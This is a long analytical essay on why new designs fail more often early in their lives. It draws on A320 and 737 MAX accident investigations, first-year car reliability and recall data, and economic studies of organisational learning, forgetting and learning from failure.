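The supervisor noticed the mode, and the two pilots discussed the flight directors, the guidance bars on their displays. Switching both off would have made the engines hold the speed again, but one stayed on. The speed fell to 106 knots in 26 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. The computers commanded full power at about 135 feet. The engines took about eight seconds to deliver it, and the aircraft hit a golf course short of the runway, killing 92 of the 146 people aboard.

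An Indian court of inquiry blamed the pilots for not reacting to the danger, but it also criticised the cockpit design. The A320's thrust levers do not move when the automatic system changes the thrust, so the pilots could not see or feel them move towards idle. They received no warning that the engines had gone to idle, and the display showed the mode in green. The court could not establish for certain why the mode had changed, because the flight recorder did not record the crew's selections.

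The pilots in the Bangalore crash had 212 and 68 hours on the A320, and the aircraft had flown only 370 hours, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Australian Aviation's *Airbus Expects No Fault in Bangalore Crash* (1990) reported that Indian Airlines had to ground its other 14 A320s during the inquiry.

Later A320 software returns the thrust system to holding speed if the aircraft slows to the lowest speed pilots can select, so the engines would speed up automatically if a crew repeated these mistakes. Airbus also added a spoken "speed, speed, speed" warning, made the speed display easier to read and restricted the use of idle/open descent near the ground. It kept the knobs and the fixed levers. At a conference in Cairo, airlines that flew the A320 had unanimously opposed levers that move.

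### Mont Sainte-Odile, January 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter crew approaching Strasbourg in an A320 meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The same knob set either the angle or the vertical speed, depending on which mode the crew had selected with a push-button. The display showed "-3.3" for a 3.3-degree descent and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper. The investigators thought the crew had probably confused the modes, though they could not rule out a fault in the control unit. The aircraft hit a mountain about 45 seconds after beginning its descent, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard.

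The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) examined pilot training and aircraft certification as well as the crew's actions. Air Inter's training programme assumed that pilots already skilled at the kind of approach flown in the accident would adapt to flying it in the A320 without particular difficulty, and gave them four practice approaches. Certification had relied largely on test pilots' first impressions. The investigating commission doubted that test pilots could predict the errors that ordinary crews make while learning a new cockpit or later in routine flying.

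The commission found at least two very similar earlier incidents in other countries, which neither Airbus nor the certifying authorities had known about. One airline had banned the angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training. The FAA also lists an A320 that nearly landed three miles short of Gatwick in July 1988, because it was in vertical speed mode when the crew had intended a three-degree path. Three and a half years before the crash, people already had the experience needed to correct the display, but they were scattered and could not change the design.

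After the accident, Airbus changed the display to show "-3300" in speed mode, as the FAA's *Airbus A320-111* explains. France began to require ground proximity warning systems, which Air Inter had rejected in the 1970s after trials produced many false alarms. In 2006, the FAA added requirements to its autopilot rule to reduce crew confusion.

Many users of an aircraft type can still be beginners years after its introduction. By January 1992 the A320 was no longer very new, and the one that crashed that month had flown 6,316 hours. Its pilots had only 162 and 61 hours on the type, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of an Airbus A320-111 on Mt Sainte-Odile*. Air Inter had at first trained volunteers, who tended to be keen or confident. From mid-1991 it also trained other pilots, some of whom struggled, and it raised the number of familiarisation flights from five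 to seven.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too readily in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked as follows:

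1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing.
2. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, for up to about ten seconds to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could interrupt MCAS and turn the stabiliser back with switches on the control wheel.
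4. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so a single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators named this reliance on one sensor as one of nine contributing factors in the first crash.

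According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within three seconds and had not examined repeated false activations. It classed the hazard as "major". Under the certification guidance for the A320, failures with major consequences had to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and catastrophic failures less than once in a billion. The FAA uses the same two figures.

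The classification depends heavily on the pilots. If false activations occur at rate $p$ and a share $q$ of crews lose control, the rate of crashes is

$$r = pq.$$

If $p$ is at the limit for a major failure, $10^{-5}$ per hour, $q$ must be no more than one in 10,000 to keep $r$ within $10^{-9}$, the limit for a catastrophe. After the first crash, the FAA assumed that 99 of 100 crews would react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). That makes $q$ one in 100 and $r$ a hundred times the limit. The Mont Sainte-Odile commission had criticised this kind of reasoning in 1993, pointing out that calling an autopilot failure "easily detectable" ignores the crews who fail to detect it.

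Pilots also had little chance to prepare, because their flight manual and training did not mention MCAS, as Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash* noted. In October 2018 mechanics fitted a faulty sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On its next flight the crew struggled to control the nose, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the Indonesian investigation, reported that the crew's defect report was incomplete and that nobody corrected the fault. On 29 October another crew lost control of the same aircraft 13 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people aboard died.

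On 7 November the FAA issued a directive on how crews should respond. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. A bad angle-of-attack reading had again set off MCAS. These pilots did switch off the stabiliser's motor, but could not turn the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

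### The crash rate and the FAA's estimate

By the time authorities grounded the MAX in March 2019, it had suffered roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The figure comes from industry officials who used unofficial data. It implies about a million flights, which gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 7.2 accidents per million, so the rate alone is weak evidence. The two crashes' shared cause is much stronger evidence, because engineers can recognise a fault behind two crashes without waiting for a long series of them.

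The FAA completed a risk analysis on 3 December 2018, between the accidents, according to FlightGlobal. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA expected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody corrected MCAS, or about one every three years. The agency still let the MAX keep flying because it believed the directive was enough until Boeing had a permanent fix, Aerospace America reported.

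The estimate was probably much too low. Spread over 4,800 aircraft and 45 years, 15.4 accidents is about 0.00007 per aircraft per year. Airlines had fewer than 400 MAXs in March 2019, so the estimate implied about a 0.8% chance of a crash in the 97 days after the analysis. Accounting for the years when the fleet was still growing might double that chance, but the directive should have reduced it. A panel of the National Academies of Sciences later recommended 13 improvements to the FAA's method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

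The MAX returned to service after a 20-month FAA review of its flight controls. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each high reading. Pilots also practise handling MCAS failures in simulators.

### The rule for changed products

The MAX inherited much of the 737's approval under a US regulation, 14 CFR 21.101. An older version of the rule, *Designation of applicable regulations*, generally let a manufacturer choose between the standards on the original certificate and current standards. By 2000 manufacturers were launching fewer new designs and repeatedly modifying old ones, so the FAA tightened the rule in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000).

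The current text, in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires the manufacturer to show that the change and the areas it affects meet the standards in force on the date of application. The rest of the aircraft can stay on older standards. So can the changed parts in some cases, for example where meeting the latest standard would be impractical or add little to safety. An appendix to the FAA's guidance (2016) covers the use of service experience as evidence for such an exception. If a change is so extensive that the FAA must investigate nearly the whole design, the manufacturer has to apply for a new certificate.

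There is a good case for this arrangement. Airlines had flown 737s for almost fifty years, and the parts that the MAX kept had a longer service record than any test programme could provide. Redesigning a proven part to meet a newer standard can introduce faults. The arrangement also lets inspectors concentrate on what is new. If manufacturers had to certify everything again, they might not improve their old aircraft.

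The MAX's problems arose where new parts depended on old ones. MCAS was new, so the rule did not exempt it from current standards, but it relied on a type of sensor that had done a less critical job on earlier 737s. A bad reading on those aircraft could set off false warnings. On the MAX it could also move the stabiliser, so the sensor's long service was poor evidence that it was safe in its new role. Boeing also expected pilots to treat a false activation like a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, but on the Lion Air flight the false activations stopped and restarted amid several other warnings.

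The rule failed, but a US House committee also blamed production pressures and a "culture of concealment", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing might have caught the problem under the same rule if it had been more open.

### Faults, unfamiliarity and inherited assumptions

| Accident | Design faults | Unfamiliar crews | Assumptions from older types |
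|---|---|---|---|
| Habsheim | None found | Little practice in applying power from idle in slow flight | None clear |
| Bangalore | Similar knobs close together, no warning of idle thrust | Confusion over thrust modes | Possibly that levers would show changes in thrust |
| Mont Sainte-Odile | Nearly identical displays for two modes | Little time on the A320 | That skill at such approaches would transfer |
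| 737 MAX, both | One sensor, repeated activation | No training on MCAS before the first crash | That pilots would quickly recognise a familiar fault |

Most of these accidents happened only because more than one kind of cause was present. A pilot with thousands of hours on the A320 would have been less likely to misread "-33", and a clearer display would have protected a beginner. The corrected display helps every later crew, but each new A320 pilot still starts with no experience flying the aircraft.

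Inherited assumptions are harder to find because past experience seems to confirm them. They also complicate the earlier formula for a successor's starting failure rate, in which old experience either helps or is lost. On the MAX, some old experience carried over and did harm, and the formula can count that harm only as a new fault. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that users will catch a new model's errors as readily as they caught the old one's.

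### What the cases leave out

These investigations began with crashes, so they cannot show how often the same conditions ended safely. All six A320 pilots had 212 hours or fewer on the type, but most pilots of a new type are new to it, so these hours mean little without knowing what share of A320 flights in those years had such inexperienced crews. If four in five did, there would be a 51% chance that all three accidents involved such a crew even if experience made no difference. If only one in five did, the chance would be below 1%.

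The Mont Sainte-Odile commission could estimate how often the control unit corrupted a pilot's command from three known cases in about 1.4 million flight hours. It had no comparable figure for how often pilots chose the wrong mode. Crews often did not report mistakes they had corrected, and under French rules those who reported them could be disciplined.

Accident investigations leave out types that had no early crashes. The cockpit of the 777, Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, may have had fewer features that could mislead pilots than the A320's, or its crews may have coped with them without crashing.

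## Defects and recalls in the first year of new car models

Unlike crash investigations, surveys of car owners cover the models that did well along with those that did badly. They also provide far more data than aviation accidents do, because an airliner type may go years without an accident, while owners of new cars in the United States report an average of nearly two problems per car in the first three months.

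Manufacturers label cars by model year, which covers roughly one year's production. A full redesign replaces the body and often the engine, transmission and other parts, although the name usually stays the same. It may also bring a new platform, the underlying structure shared by several models. Volkswagen, for example, fixes certain points on the chassis and lets everything else vary, according to International Business Times' *Automotive Recalls Will Only Increase, But It’s Not Why You’d Think*. A mid-life update changes fewer parts, and a carried-over model continues from the previous year without a redesign. A design typically stays in production for five to seven years, according to *To Get the Most Reliable New Car, It Pays to Wait*, an analysis of 2019 data by Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products.

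### Problems per 100 vehicles

J.D. Power, a market research company, surveys buyers after 90 days and, in a separate study, after three years. It counts the problems they report per 100 vehicles, with an awkward cupholder counting the same as a failed transmission. The 90-day study combines a 227-question survey with repair records from dealers. The three-year survey covers 184 kinds of problem.

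The figures below come from J.D. Power's *Fewer Physical Vehicle Controls and More Problematic Touchscreen* (2025) and *Vehicle Dependability Still Suffering Due to Pandemic Aftershocks* (2025).

| | After 90 days | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Model year of the cars | 2025 | 2022 |
| Owners surveyed | 92,694 | 34,175 |
| Problems per 100, newly launched models | 203 | 241 |
| Problems per 100, carried-over models | 190 | 196 |
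| Excess for launched models | 7% | 23% |
| Launched models that beat their segment's average | 2 of 18 | 4 of 27 |

With so many owners, chance differences between individual cars hardly matter, but the number of models is small. If we guess that models' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 problems per 100 vehicles, the average of 18 models has a standard error of $25/\sqrt{18} \approx 6$, and a 95% interval for the 13-point gap at 90 days runs from about 1 to 25. The same calculation for the 45-point gap at three years gives about 36 to 54.

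The 90-day gap was also unusually large in 2025. Models launched that year had more problems than those launched in any other year since J.D. Power redesigned the survey in 2020, and the company's director of auto benchmarking said that good and bad launches typically balance out. The three-year survey covers cars built during the supply shortages after the pandemic, which may have especially hurt models just entering production.

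J.D. Power's *Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality* (2026) reported that the overall average had improved to 175 problems per 100 cars after 90 days, based on 78,514 owners. Its *Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit* (2026) reported that the average after three years had worsened slightly to 204, based on 33,268 owners. Neither announcement gave separate figures for newly launched and carried-over models.

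Consumer Reports asks its members about problems in up to 20 areas of their cars over the previous 12 months, and gives more weight to serious ones. Its 2025 survey covered about 380,000 vehicles. Its head of car testing said in a press release that new and redesigned models are "almost always the most problematic" in their first model year (Consumer Reports, 2025). The December 2026 survey covered about 320,000 vehicles and put the new Audi Q5 among the worst models because of faults in its electrical equipment and electronics, according to *Названы самые надежные автомарки 2026 года* in the Russian motoring magazine Za Rulem.

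### Faults and unfamiliar controls

Owners report many problems that don't involve a broken part. In the 2025 survey, they complained about having to tap through several screens to change the temperature or open a garage door. They also reported more trouble with cupholders, largely because they had started carrying bigger bottles. In China, design complaints have become the main quality problem as malfunctions decline, according to J.D. Power's *Chinese Domestic Brands Prevail in Initial Quality Study for the First Time* (2026).

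Newly launched models seem to have more than their share of such complaints. In 2025 they needed fewer repair visits than carried-over models, even though their owners reported more problems. Dealers may have had no remedy for some early faults, but a simpler explanation is that dealers can't repair problems such as confusing menus. J.D. Power found that launched models trailed carried-over ones most in owners' satisfaction with the infotainment system and with setting up the car through its app.

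Unfamiliarity works differently here than in the A320 crashes. Every owner in the first survey had owned the car for about 90 days, whether the design was new or old, so owners of newly launched models had no less experience with their own cars. Those who had traded in an older version, however, may have had more habits to unlearn.

Confusing controls probably don't explain the whole first-year effect. If they did, the gap should shrink as owners get used to them, but it was larger after three years, and launched models did worse in all nine categories, including engines and seats. The two surveys cover different cars and ask different questions, so they don't show that the gap grows over time.

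### Technology and manufacturer

New models often introduce new technology, which could make redesigns in general look more defect-prone than they are. In the 90-day survey, battery-electric cars had 212 problems per 100 cars and petrol cars had 184. If the share of electric cars was 46 percentage points higher among launched models than among carried-over ones, that alone would produce the 13-point gap between the two groups, and a smaller difference in share would explain part of it.

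The gap at three years is harder to explain by technology. Plug-in hybrids had the worst average, 242, and ordinary hybrids the best, 199. Even if every launched model had been a plug-in hybrid and every carried-over model an ordinary hybrid, these averages would produce a gap of 43 points, slightly less than the actual 45.

A manufacturer's experience with a technology seems to affect reliability more than the technology's complexity does. Hybrids have both a petrol engine and an electric motor, yet Consumer Reports found they had about 15% fewer problems than petrol cars, while electric cars and plug-in hybrids had about 80% more. Consumer Reports' *Who Makes the Most Reliable New Cars?* attributes the hybrids' good record partly to the many years Toyota, Hyundai and Kia have been building them.

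Differences between brands are harder to rule out. Lexus had 140 problems per 100 vehicles after three years, 62 below the average for all cars, so new models could look worse if less reliable brands launched more of them. J.D. Power's comparison with segment averages avoids comparing pickups with small saloons. If each launched model had an even chance of beating its segment's average, the chance of two or fewer out of 18 doing so would be about 1 in 1,500. The real odds are less extreme because sister models share parts and tend to do well or badly together.

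Manufacturers also withdraw bad models, which makes the carried-over group look more reliable. Za Rulem reported that Honda reached first place in the December 2026 ranking largely because it had dropped two troublesome models, the Prologue and the Ridgeline. Dropping them would raise Honda's average even if its other cars had not improved.

The fairest comparison is between a model and its own predecessor. WTKR's *Consumer Reports vehicle redesigns can drag down car reliability* (2019) describes six models that had average or better reliability in 2018 and became less reliable after a redesign for 2019. Consumer Reports chose those six to illustrate its advice, so they can't be used to estimate how often redesigns reduce reliability. The redesigned Toyota Avalon and Lexus ES had well-above-average reliability in the same year.

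Across its 2019 survey, Consumer Reports predicted below-average reliability for 45% of new or redesigned models and above-average reliability for 33%. These predictions relied partly on the record of the brand and of the previous generation, so they may understate the problems that a redesign causes. The advice to avoid the first model year is sound on average, but a buyer who chooses a first-year model from a reliable brand could easily do better than one who chooses an old design from an unreliable brand. The new model may also be safer in a crash, which is a reason not to wait.

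### Two or three years of corrections

According to the 2019 analysis, manufacturers generally took two to three years, and sometimes longer, to fix the problems in a redesigned model. With five to seven years between redesigns, a model spends between 29% and 60% of its production run in this early period. A manufacturer that redesigned a car every two years might never build a version with its early problems fixed.

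The time needed to work out the faults in a redesigned car can vary by years, as it did with the BMW X3. After the 2011 redesign, BMW needed until the 2016 model to work them out. It redesigned the car again for 2018, and the 2019 model had above-average reliability. The 2018 cars still had well-below-average reliability because the later corrections did not repair cars already on the road.

Software updates could close that gap, but few owners notice a benefit. In J.D. Power's 2026 three-year survey, 40% of owners had received an update in the past year. Of these, 27% said it had improved the car and 58% noticed no difference.

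Toyota's recent redesigns recovered at different speeds. Consumer Reports scored the Camry 56 out of 100 after its redesign for 2025 and 74 a year later, and the Tacoma pickup went from below to above average within a year. The larger Tundra, new for 2022, reached average only in the 2025 survey and was lowering Toyota's score again a year later. Consumer Reports averages up to three model years, so a rating can stay low after the factory has fixed the fault.

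### Recalls as a delayed measure

Recalls concern safety defects, so they are more closely related to accidents than complaints about cupholders are. A US manufacturer that decides on a recall must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a chronology of the events that led to the decision. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022), in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, used these chronologies to date each step in 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers between 2009 and 2018.

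The time between learning of a defect and deciding on a recall varies widely. BMW decided on a recall 16 days after a brake disc failed during a test drive at one of its factories. General Motors took 59 days after a supplier reported a fault in its assembly of steering parts. Toyota took 429 days on average. At that pace, even a defect discovered on the first day of production would not lead to a recall until the second model year's cars had started leaving the factory.

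The result also depends on the starting point used to measure the time. Eilert and colleagues (2017) found that Toyota was the fastest manufacturer, at 214 days, but they counted from when the government opened an investigation. Astvansh and colleagues counted from when the manufacturer first became aware of the defect, and they included recalls that involved no investigation.

Older cars have had more time to be recalled, so total recalls per model can make new designs look safer than they are. Suppose two models have the same hidden defect, and each year somebody has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance of a recall is 20% after one year and $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, after ten years, so the older model would seem more than four times as likely to be defective. Most of the 53.2 million cars recalled in the United States in 2016 were older models with newly discovered problems, according to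 Edmunds' *Why are so many cars being recalled*. A fair comparison would count only the recalls within the same number of years after each car's production.

*Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* matched seven years of North American assembly-line data with NHTSA's records and identified three factors behind later manufacturing-related recalls: the number of factory-installed options, the number of models on each assembly line, and how close the plant was running to capacity. A redesign that adds options or puts another model on a busy line could therefore lead to more recalls even if the design is sound.

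Shared parts create another counting problem. Hyundai, Kia and Genesis use the same charging control unit in their electric cars, and owners have reported trouble with it in at least four models. An analyst could count that as one fault or as a separate fault in each model. Gopal (2024) notes in *August 2024* that people often blame shared platforms and parts for the growth in US recalls over the past 20 years.

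### Proven parts and shared parts

Reusing proven parts probably does soften the early rise in defects. Consumer Reports credits the reliability of Subaru, Toyota and Lexus partly to cautious redesigns, and in December 2026 it again attributed Subaru's success to carrying over platforms and powertrains, as quoted in AutoSpies' *Consumer Reports Ranks Subaru As Best Brand* (2026). Mazda's CX-70 and CX-90, which have a new engine, transmission and platform, were still unreliable in their second year. Toyota's Tundra, which also had a new platform and new engines, is better evidence because it recovered slowly while other redesigns from the same company did better. However, these few examples are not a random sample.

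A part shared between several current models, however, may be just as new as the cars. Ramdas and Randall studied the reliability of shared parts in *Does Component Sharing Help or Hurt Reliability?*, using the average time before a part fails. Parts designed for one product tended to be more reliable than shared ones, according to London Business School's *Does component sharing help or hurt reliability*. A shared part has to suit several cars, so it may not fit each one as exactly as a part made for that car alone.

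Glauber and Kretschmer (2026), in *Task co-use and product improvement*, found that US car models that shared components between 2006 and 2015 started out less reliable than those that did not, but that this disadvantage shrank with experience. The models improved partly through defects that had affected only their sister models, because a manufacturer that corrects a shared part for one car corrects it for the others.

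The effect of reusing a factory is less clear, because a new manufacturer usually lacks every kind of experience. Rivian and Lucid, which build only electric cars, still have quality problems like those of Tesla's early years, according to Consumer Reports. Some of these problems may come from production staff who are still learning, but some must come from the designs.

The early rise is much smaller in cars than in the aviation data. Newly launched models had 7% to 23% more problems than carried-over ones, whereas Woch and colleagues found accidents to be about seven times as frequent in a Boeing variant's first two years. But most of the car problems were minor, so a modest rise in complaints could hide a larger rise in dangerous failures. The car data are more useful for showing how reused and shared parts produce carry-over. A new model that uses a part with years of service also gets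 the corrections already made to it. If ten models share a new part, they all get its faults and, later, its repairs.

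## Studies of how organisations learn, forget and transfer experience

Only some of what a manufacturer learns is built into its parts. Much of the rest is in its staff, tools and routines, where it can fade with time or lose its value when the product changes. Economists have measured both kinds of loss, mostly in factories.

### Learning curves with forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that aircraft took less labour to build as a company built more of them. The usual formula for this is

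$$y = A E^{-b},$$

where $y$ is the labour, cost or number of defects per unit, $E$ is experience, $A$ is the value of $y$ when experience is one unit, and $b$ sets the speed of improvement. In the simplest version, $E$ is the number of units built so far. Each doubling of $E$ multiplies $y$ by $2^{-b}$. Wright's estimates led engineers to expect a 20% fall with each doubling, which makes $b$ about 0.32. The F-16's cumulative mishap rate fell at almost the same pace.

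Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. That was sensible, because costs can fall as output grows for reasons other than learning, such as better machines.

In the simplest version, experience can only grow. A second version lets some of it fade each month:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1},$$

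where $q$ is the month's output and $\delta$ is the share of experience that survives a month. Suppose a factory has experience worth 100 aircraft, keeps 96% of it each month and builds two aircraft a month. A month later its experience is $0.96 \times 100 + 2 = 98$. The factory is still building aircraft, but it would have to build four a month to stop its experience from shrinking. At two a month, experience drifts down towards 50, where the monthly loss equals the monthly output. If $b$ is 0.63, each aircraft then takes 55% more labour than it did at the start.

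In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard estimated those values of $\delta$ and $b$ from Lockheed's records for the L-1011, an airliner built between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed made only 250 of them, and its output varied between 4 and 42 a year. Labour per aircraft fell until the 112th, which took about a sixth as much as the first, and then rose to a second peak in 1980. A simple learning curve cannot produce this rise, but one that includes forgetting fits both the fall and the rise. Lockheed retained an estimated 96% of its experience each month, or 61% over a year.

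Other things could have raised costs. The workers went on strike in late 1977, and Lockheed had trouble speeding up production after 1978. Benkard tested both explanations and found that neither accounted for much of the rise. Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who had analysed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, asked whether workers really forget when an assembly line slows down or whether other disruptions are to blame, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?*

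Lockheed's workforce was also unusually unstable. Under the union contract, senior workers could claim better jobs as they opened up and take over junior workers' jobs during layoffs. One opening could move as many as ten people into new positions, and Lockheed had to retrain them. A company with a steadier workforce would probably forget more slowly.

The best-known case of organisational forgetting has not held up well. It comes from the US shipyards that built large numbers of a standard cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, during the Second World War. According to kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple modelled the yards' output as depending on past production, with older production counting for less. They concluded in 1990 that the yards lost between 15% and 25% of their knowledge a month. At those rates, only 3% to 14% would remain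 after a year.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the question using records from the US National Archives, which let him account for changes in the mix of ships. He found much slower forgetting and concluded that the true rate may well be zero. kingcnut gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave between 48% and 69% of the original knowledge after a year. Two careful analyses of the same shipbuilding programme disagree about whether the yards forgot nearly everything within a year or possibly nothing.

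Organisations can forget because people leave or because those who stay get out of practice. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated these causes using data on ambulance companies and their workers, and found that the workers' own skills faded considerably. An organisation that keeps its staff can therefore still lose their skills if they stop doing the work.

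### New workers and new products

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through one assembly plant over a production year. The plant had just switched to a redesigned car and to working in teams. Its software recorded problems at several hundred points on the assembly line. Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in the first eight weeks, and to about 10 by the end of the year. The exponent $b$ was about 0.3, so each doubling of output cut defects by about 19%.

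Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift. The new workers had spent one week watching the first shift. If the plant's experience had resided mostly in the first shift's workers, the second shift should have begun with far more defects. Instead, it had slightly fewer than the first shift from the outset, and averaged 5% to 10% fewer over the year.

Levitt and colleagues concluded that much of what the plant had learned was in its equipment or its organisation. For example, someone may have adjusted a tool or rearranged a workstation, and the next person to work there would benefit without knowing why. Data on absent workers support this, since defects rose only slightly when more people were away.

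The plant did much worse when the product changed. It introduced a second variant of the car 17 weeks after the first, using the same workers and the same platform. The second variant began with many more defects than the first had by then, though fewer than the first had at its own launch, and took four weeks to catch up. A third variant arrived 13 weeks later and did not catch up that year. In the last 12 weeks it averaged about 16 defects per car, twice as many as the other two.

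Launching a variant also affected cars the plant already knew how to build. Defects in the first variant rose by almost 30% while the plant was starting production of the third, a specialised version of the first. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the new car's problems took resources away from the old one.

Lockheed had a similar setback in 1978, when it introduced the L-1011-500, a variant with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different layout for cargo and catering. Benkard estimated that building one of the earlier aircraft gave Lockheed only about 70% as much experience for building the -500 as building a -500 did. If $\lambda$ is this share, the first aircraft of a new variant needs

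$$\frac{y_{\text{new}}}{y_{\text{old}}} = \lambda^{-b} = 0.70^{-0.63} \approx 1.25$$

times as much labour as another of the old kind, or 25% more. Lockheed built both variants in the same plants, so Benkard expected even less experience to transfer between entirely different aircraft.

Memory chips show how small the transfer can be. A manufacturer may have to throw away 90% of its first chips of a new kind, but with practice that share can fall below 10%. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied 32 companies and seven generations of memory chip between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience within a generation. Experience with the previous generation made a substantial and statistically significant difference in only two of the seven cases tested. In those two, making a chip of the previous generation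 added 36% and 13% as much experience as making a new one.

Their estimate for a third case was 31%, but its 95% interval runs from below zero to about 70%, so the transfer could have been large or absent. They had no data on the companies' costs, so they inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumption about how demand responds to price. Their method gave each company its own starting level of cost, partly to allow for research the company had done before production began. If engineers used lessons from the old chip to design a better process for the new one, some of that benefit could have been counted in the starting level instead of the estimated transfer.

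Other chip studies found more transfer. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning between generations was "pervasive" in EPROMs, a different type of memory chip. Cabral and Leiblein (2001) found that companies with production experience in one generation of technology were more likely to adopt the next. They found no such link for experience with older generations, which suggests that experience loses its value quickly.

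The car plant and chip plant studies tested different changes, so they don't show that car plants transfer experience better than chip plants. The car plant's second shift brought in new people to build the same car with the same tools. A new chip generation is a new product, and can require a different fabrication process and new photomasks, the stencils that define the circuits. Much of the skill in making chips consists of refining that process and those masks. The car plant also had a setback when it changed its product, although a milder one because the variants shared a platform.

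Moving production can also cause losses. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that some of the knowledge engineers gain while developing a process applies only where they developed it. The paper also attributes the learning curve in chipmaking to deliberate efforts to improve production, not simply to making more chips.

### Costs, defects and danger

Nearly all of these studies measure labour, costs or defects in production, and none measures how an airliner's accident rate changes as airlines fly it. A factory's productivity can rise even while its products become more dangerous.

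That seems to have happened at Calship, one of the largest Liberty shipyards. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that as output per worker rose there, capital equipment increased and quality fell. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew's lives. A study that looked only at output per worker would have counted some of this as successful learning.

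The car plant's record is more encouraging. Its inspectors picked 15 to 20 finished cars a day and scored every fault they found. A slightly uneven gap beside the bonnet counted as one point, and headlights that did not come on counted as 20. The most serious faults declined fastest, so the plant apparently dealt first with the problems that mattered most to drivers. Cars with more defects on the assembly line cost the company more in warranty repairs.

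Production also gives faster feedback than operation. Factory staff see most of their mistakes within hours and can check whether a change worked on the next few hundred cars. An airline may fly for years before a rare combination of faults causes a crash. Operating experience therefore probably accumulates more slowly than these factory curves suggest, at least for rare and severe failures.

### Learning from failed launches

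Failed rocket launches are closer to accidents, because they usually destroy the rocket. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) analysed more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they found that organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, the organisations had kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

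In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated only briefly. In 2003 the same kind of event led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven. This time investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. The foam loss on Atlantis was evidence of the same danger, but NASA had less reason to examine it because the flight succeeded.

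The statistics are less convincing than the example. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed that the standard method in this field, which they say Madsen and Desai used, can find learning where there is none. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of what had happened before, and then estimated how the chance of failure depended on the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Over many such data sets, the method gave statistically significant results about half the time, when it should have done so about 5% of the time.

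Part of the error comes from how the method groups attempts. For example, one group contains all the attempts after the third failure, up to and including the fourth. Every attempt in this group has three earlier failures, but the number of earlier successes rises. The group's only failure always comes last, when that number is highest, so successes appear to raise the risk. Because the real risk is constant, the calculation offsets this apparent increase by making past failures appear to lower the risk.

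Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the launch data, and they note that additional controls may weaken the problem. But Madsen and Desai obtained the 89% and 34% figures by adding forgetting to their statistical model, so these may be unreliable too. When Bennett and Snyder applied a better method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure. In some versions of the analysis, one failed operation made another more likely.

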